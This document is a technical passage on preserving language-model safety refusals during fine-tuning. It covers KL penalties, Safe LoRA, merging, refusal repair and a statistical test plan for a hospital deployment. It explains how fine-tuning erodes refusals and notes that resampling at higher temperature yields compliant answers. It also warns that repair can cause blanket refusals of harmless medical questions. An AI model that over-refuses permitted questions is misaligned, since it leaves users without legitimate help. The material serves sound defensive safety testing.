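Here p₀ is the downloaded model's distribution over the next token, p is the current model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, given a harmful request, the downloaded model assigns probability 0.95 to a first word that begins a refusal and 0.05 to one that begins compliance. If training changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, the KL divergence is 0.33. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the logits is β(p − p₀), so it is zero at the start of training and grows as p moves away from p₀.

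The effect depends heavily on the prompts used to compute the penalty. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute it on the training examples themselves. This is convenient, because it needs no other data and a program using LoRA can obtain p₀ by switching the adapter off. But the penalty then works directly against the task. The two gradients on a recorded token cancel when

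p = (1 + βp₀) / (1 + β)

A recorded token that starts with a probability of 0.20 can rise only to 0.60 when β is 1, but can reach 0.93 when β is 0.1. The limit is lowest for the tokens that were least likely under the downloaded model, such as the name of a local protocol, and these are often the ones the hospital most wants to teach.

Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty was effective against emergent misalignment, but models trained with it learned poorly on an arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from the original model's. The best method overall in their comparison was to mix into the training data ordinary helpful examples that the original model predicted well and deliberately misaligned models predicted badly. Many of the examples that ranked highest on this measure were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made answers to general questions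 less coherent. But the researchers were testing for emergent misalignment, so their result does not justify dropping refusals from the hospital's own mix.

The developer can avoid this direct conflict by computing the penalty on harmful requests and a range of ordinary questions from outside the dataset. Only the prompts are needed, because the downloaded model supplies the probabilities to match. Dark Experience Replay uses much the same method but matches logits instead of probabilities. The penalty still protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of request that the chosen prompts cover.

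A low average penalty can also hide serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a model can meet a limit on the average decline in safety while getting much worse on some prompts. For example, if the loss on 95 refusals stays the same and the loss on five others rises by 2, the average loss across all 100 rises by only 0.1.

Penalising changes in the weights instead of the predictions worked badly when Kim and colleagues penalised all weight changes equally. Compliance fell only from 16.0% to 14.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and did not fall after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues compared, multiplies each weight's squared change by an entry of the Fisher matrix, so it penalises changes more in weights that refusals are more sensitive to.

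Two other methods restrain only certain tokens. Qi and colleagues use a loss function that limits changes to the first tokens of an answer, and the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restrains tokens that matter for safety.

### Correcting or merging the weights

Safe LoRA changes the adapter after training and needs no safety data. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's and treats the difference as the part of the weight space that post-training used for safety. It then projects each LoRA update onto that part, but keeps the original update if its cosine similarity to the projection is high enough. For a two-dimensional example, if the safety direction is (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0.6. Safe LoRA would replace the update with (3, 0) if the threshold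 were 0.7, but would leave it unchanged if the threshold were 0.5.

Other methods work during training. SaLoRA is designed to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts, and AsFT keeps each update in line with the safety direction.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA with several settings. The table gives task accuracy, then the percentage of harmful answers, for ordinary LoRA and for the safest and the most accurate versions of Safe LoRA.

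| Model and task | LoRA | Safe LoRA (safest) | Safe LoRA (most accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5, 6.9 | 49.7, 2.5 | 67.8, 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1, 3.6 | 67.7, 3.3 | 69.9, 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8, 7.0 | 71.0, 5.1 | 81.6, 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7, 5.7 | 67.8, 6.6 | 75.9, 9.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, the most accurate version improved accuracy and safety on mathematics but reduced both on science. A developer cannot know in advance which result they will get. The table may also make Safe LoRA look slightly better than it is, because the researchers picked the safest versions after seeing the safety scores.

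Ponkshe and colleagues challenged the idea behind these methods in 2025, arguing that safety directions are not distinct from the directions a model uses for other purposes. If they are right, a projection that protects refusals will often remove part of what the model learned about the task, which would fit the lost accuracy in the table. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that moving a model along their safety and danger directions made it steadily safer or less safe, but this does not show that the directions affect only safety. According to the curvature argument, training can also bend towards sensitive directions later, even if the first step avoids them.

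Merging is simpler, because it moves the whole fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the downloaded one:

merged weights = (1 − a) × downloaded weights + a × fine-tuned weights

With LoRA, this only means multiplying the adapter by *a*. Farn and colleagues propose merging to keep safety without extra safety data. When Kim and colleagues gave the downloaded weights a share of 0.5, helpfulness stayed fairly steady and harmful compliance apparently fell below 3%. The hospital could try five values of *a* in an afternoon, since none needs more training. But *Lost in Refusal* found that applying just a quarter of the fine-tuning change still raised the rate of harmful answers, so a merged model needs the same tests as any other.

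### Repairing refusals after training

If tests show that refusals have weakened, the developer can train the model briefly on refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ten examples were enough to repair one model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* changes the weights more selectively, making harmful answers less likely while keeping performance on the task the same. It also argues that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour instead of erasing it, which fits the evidence from probes.

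Repair can take only a handful of examples, but those examples could teach the model to refuse anything that mentions poison or overdose. After the repair, the developer therefore needs to retest the model on harmless questions and test it on harmful requests that were not in the repair data. A developer who fine-tunes the model again should not assume that the repair will last.

None of these methods can preserve refusals that the downloaded model never had. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) leaves out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because the unmodified model refused only 16–18% of a standard set of harmful requests.

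It is hard to say which method is best because, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues note, the field still lacks a systematic comparison across models, settings and uses. For the hospital, a sensible start is to use a low learning rate and mix a small share of the downloaded model's own refusals into the training data. Both are easy to try, and neither requires discarding data.

### Why one safety score is not enough

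Fraser and colleagues studied how much safety scores vary for reasons unrelated to the method under test. They trained two small open-weight models on Dolly and Alpaca with five random seeds, and also trained one of them on its own answers. They saved each model after each of five epochs and tested the resulting 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests.

The largest difference between seeds was for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly. Depending on the seed, it complied with 73% or 82% of the requests. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset in Cao and colleagues' larger experiment, refusals weakened by at least 10 points with some of the three seeds but not others.

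The same model can also give different answers to the same request. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a fine-tuned Llama was asked for an insult aimed at Asian students. It criticised the user in one answer and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. Scores from repeated tests generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Part of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures T, it divides the logits by T before applying the softmax and picks at random from the resulting probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives a probability of 0.70 to a first token that leads to a refusal and 0.30 to one that leads to compliance. At temperature 0, it always refuses. At 0.7, it complies 23% of the time, and a user who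 asks five times has a 73% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

Fraser and colleagues compared these two temperatures. On average, the Llama models complied more often at 0.7, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The researchers recommend testing at every setting available to users.

The number of test requests limits precision too. If a model complies with 20 of 100 requests, its true rate on requests of that kind could easily be higher or lower than 20%. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

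(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. For 20 out of 100, the interval runs from 13% to 29%. For 80 out of 400, it runs from 16% to 24%. Even a model that complies with none of 100 requests could have a true rate of almost 4%. The interval does not include differences between seeds or mistakes by the judge.

Using the same requests before and after training makes the comparison more precise. Suppose compliance rises from 12 to 20 out of 100. If ten requests changed from refusal to compliance and two changed the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If 16 changed to compliance and eight to refusal, it would happen about 15% of the time. Looking at the individual changes also shows whether the new failures are all about one subject, which an average would not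 show.

The conclusion can also depend on which judge scores the answers and which requests are used to test the model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a search for refusal phrases and the safety classifier Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of these cases, the search found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

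Cao and colleagues suggest supplementing these tests with their frozen probe at the chat template's last token, which takes less work because it needs no generated answers and no judge. Within one model, the probe ranked fine-tuned versions fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened (rank correlations from −0.69 to −0.93). It cannot replace the tests, because the same reading can correspond to different amounts of weakening in different models. For example, Qwen3-32B kept more of the original separation than some versions of Gemma did, yet its refusals had weakened more.

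### A test plan for the hospital

1. Before training, collect about 400 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Include pharmacy questions in both groups, and keep all of them out of the training and repair data.
2. Run the downloaded model on every request, using the chat template, system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) and temperature that the finished product will use. Draw several answers to each request if the temperature is above zero.
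3. Train with at least three seeds, and run the same requests through each fine-tuned model in the same way.
4. Use one judge throughout, and give incoherent answers their own label. Have a person read a sample of the judgements without knowing which model wrote the answers.
5. Report harmful compliance, the share of harmless requests answered, and accuracy on the held-out pharmacy questions together. In one comparison in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, two methods had the same rate of harmful answers, but one reached 87.2% accuracy on the task and the other 77.2%, barely above the starting model's 75.9%.
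6. Decide before seeing the results how large a rise in harmful compliance and how large a fall in harmless answers would rule a model out.
7. Deploy one of the models that passed, not a new one trained with the same settings. Repeat the tests after any repair, merging or compression, and whenever the system prompt changes.
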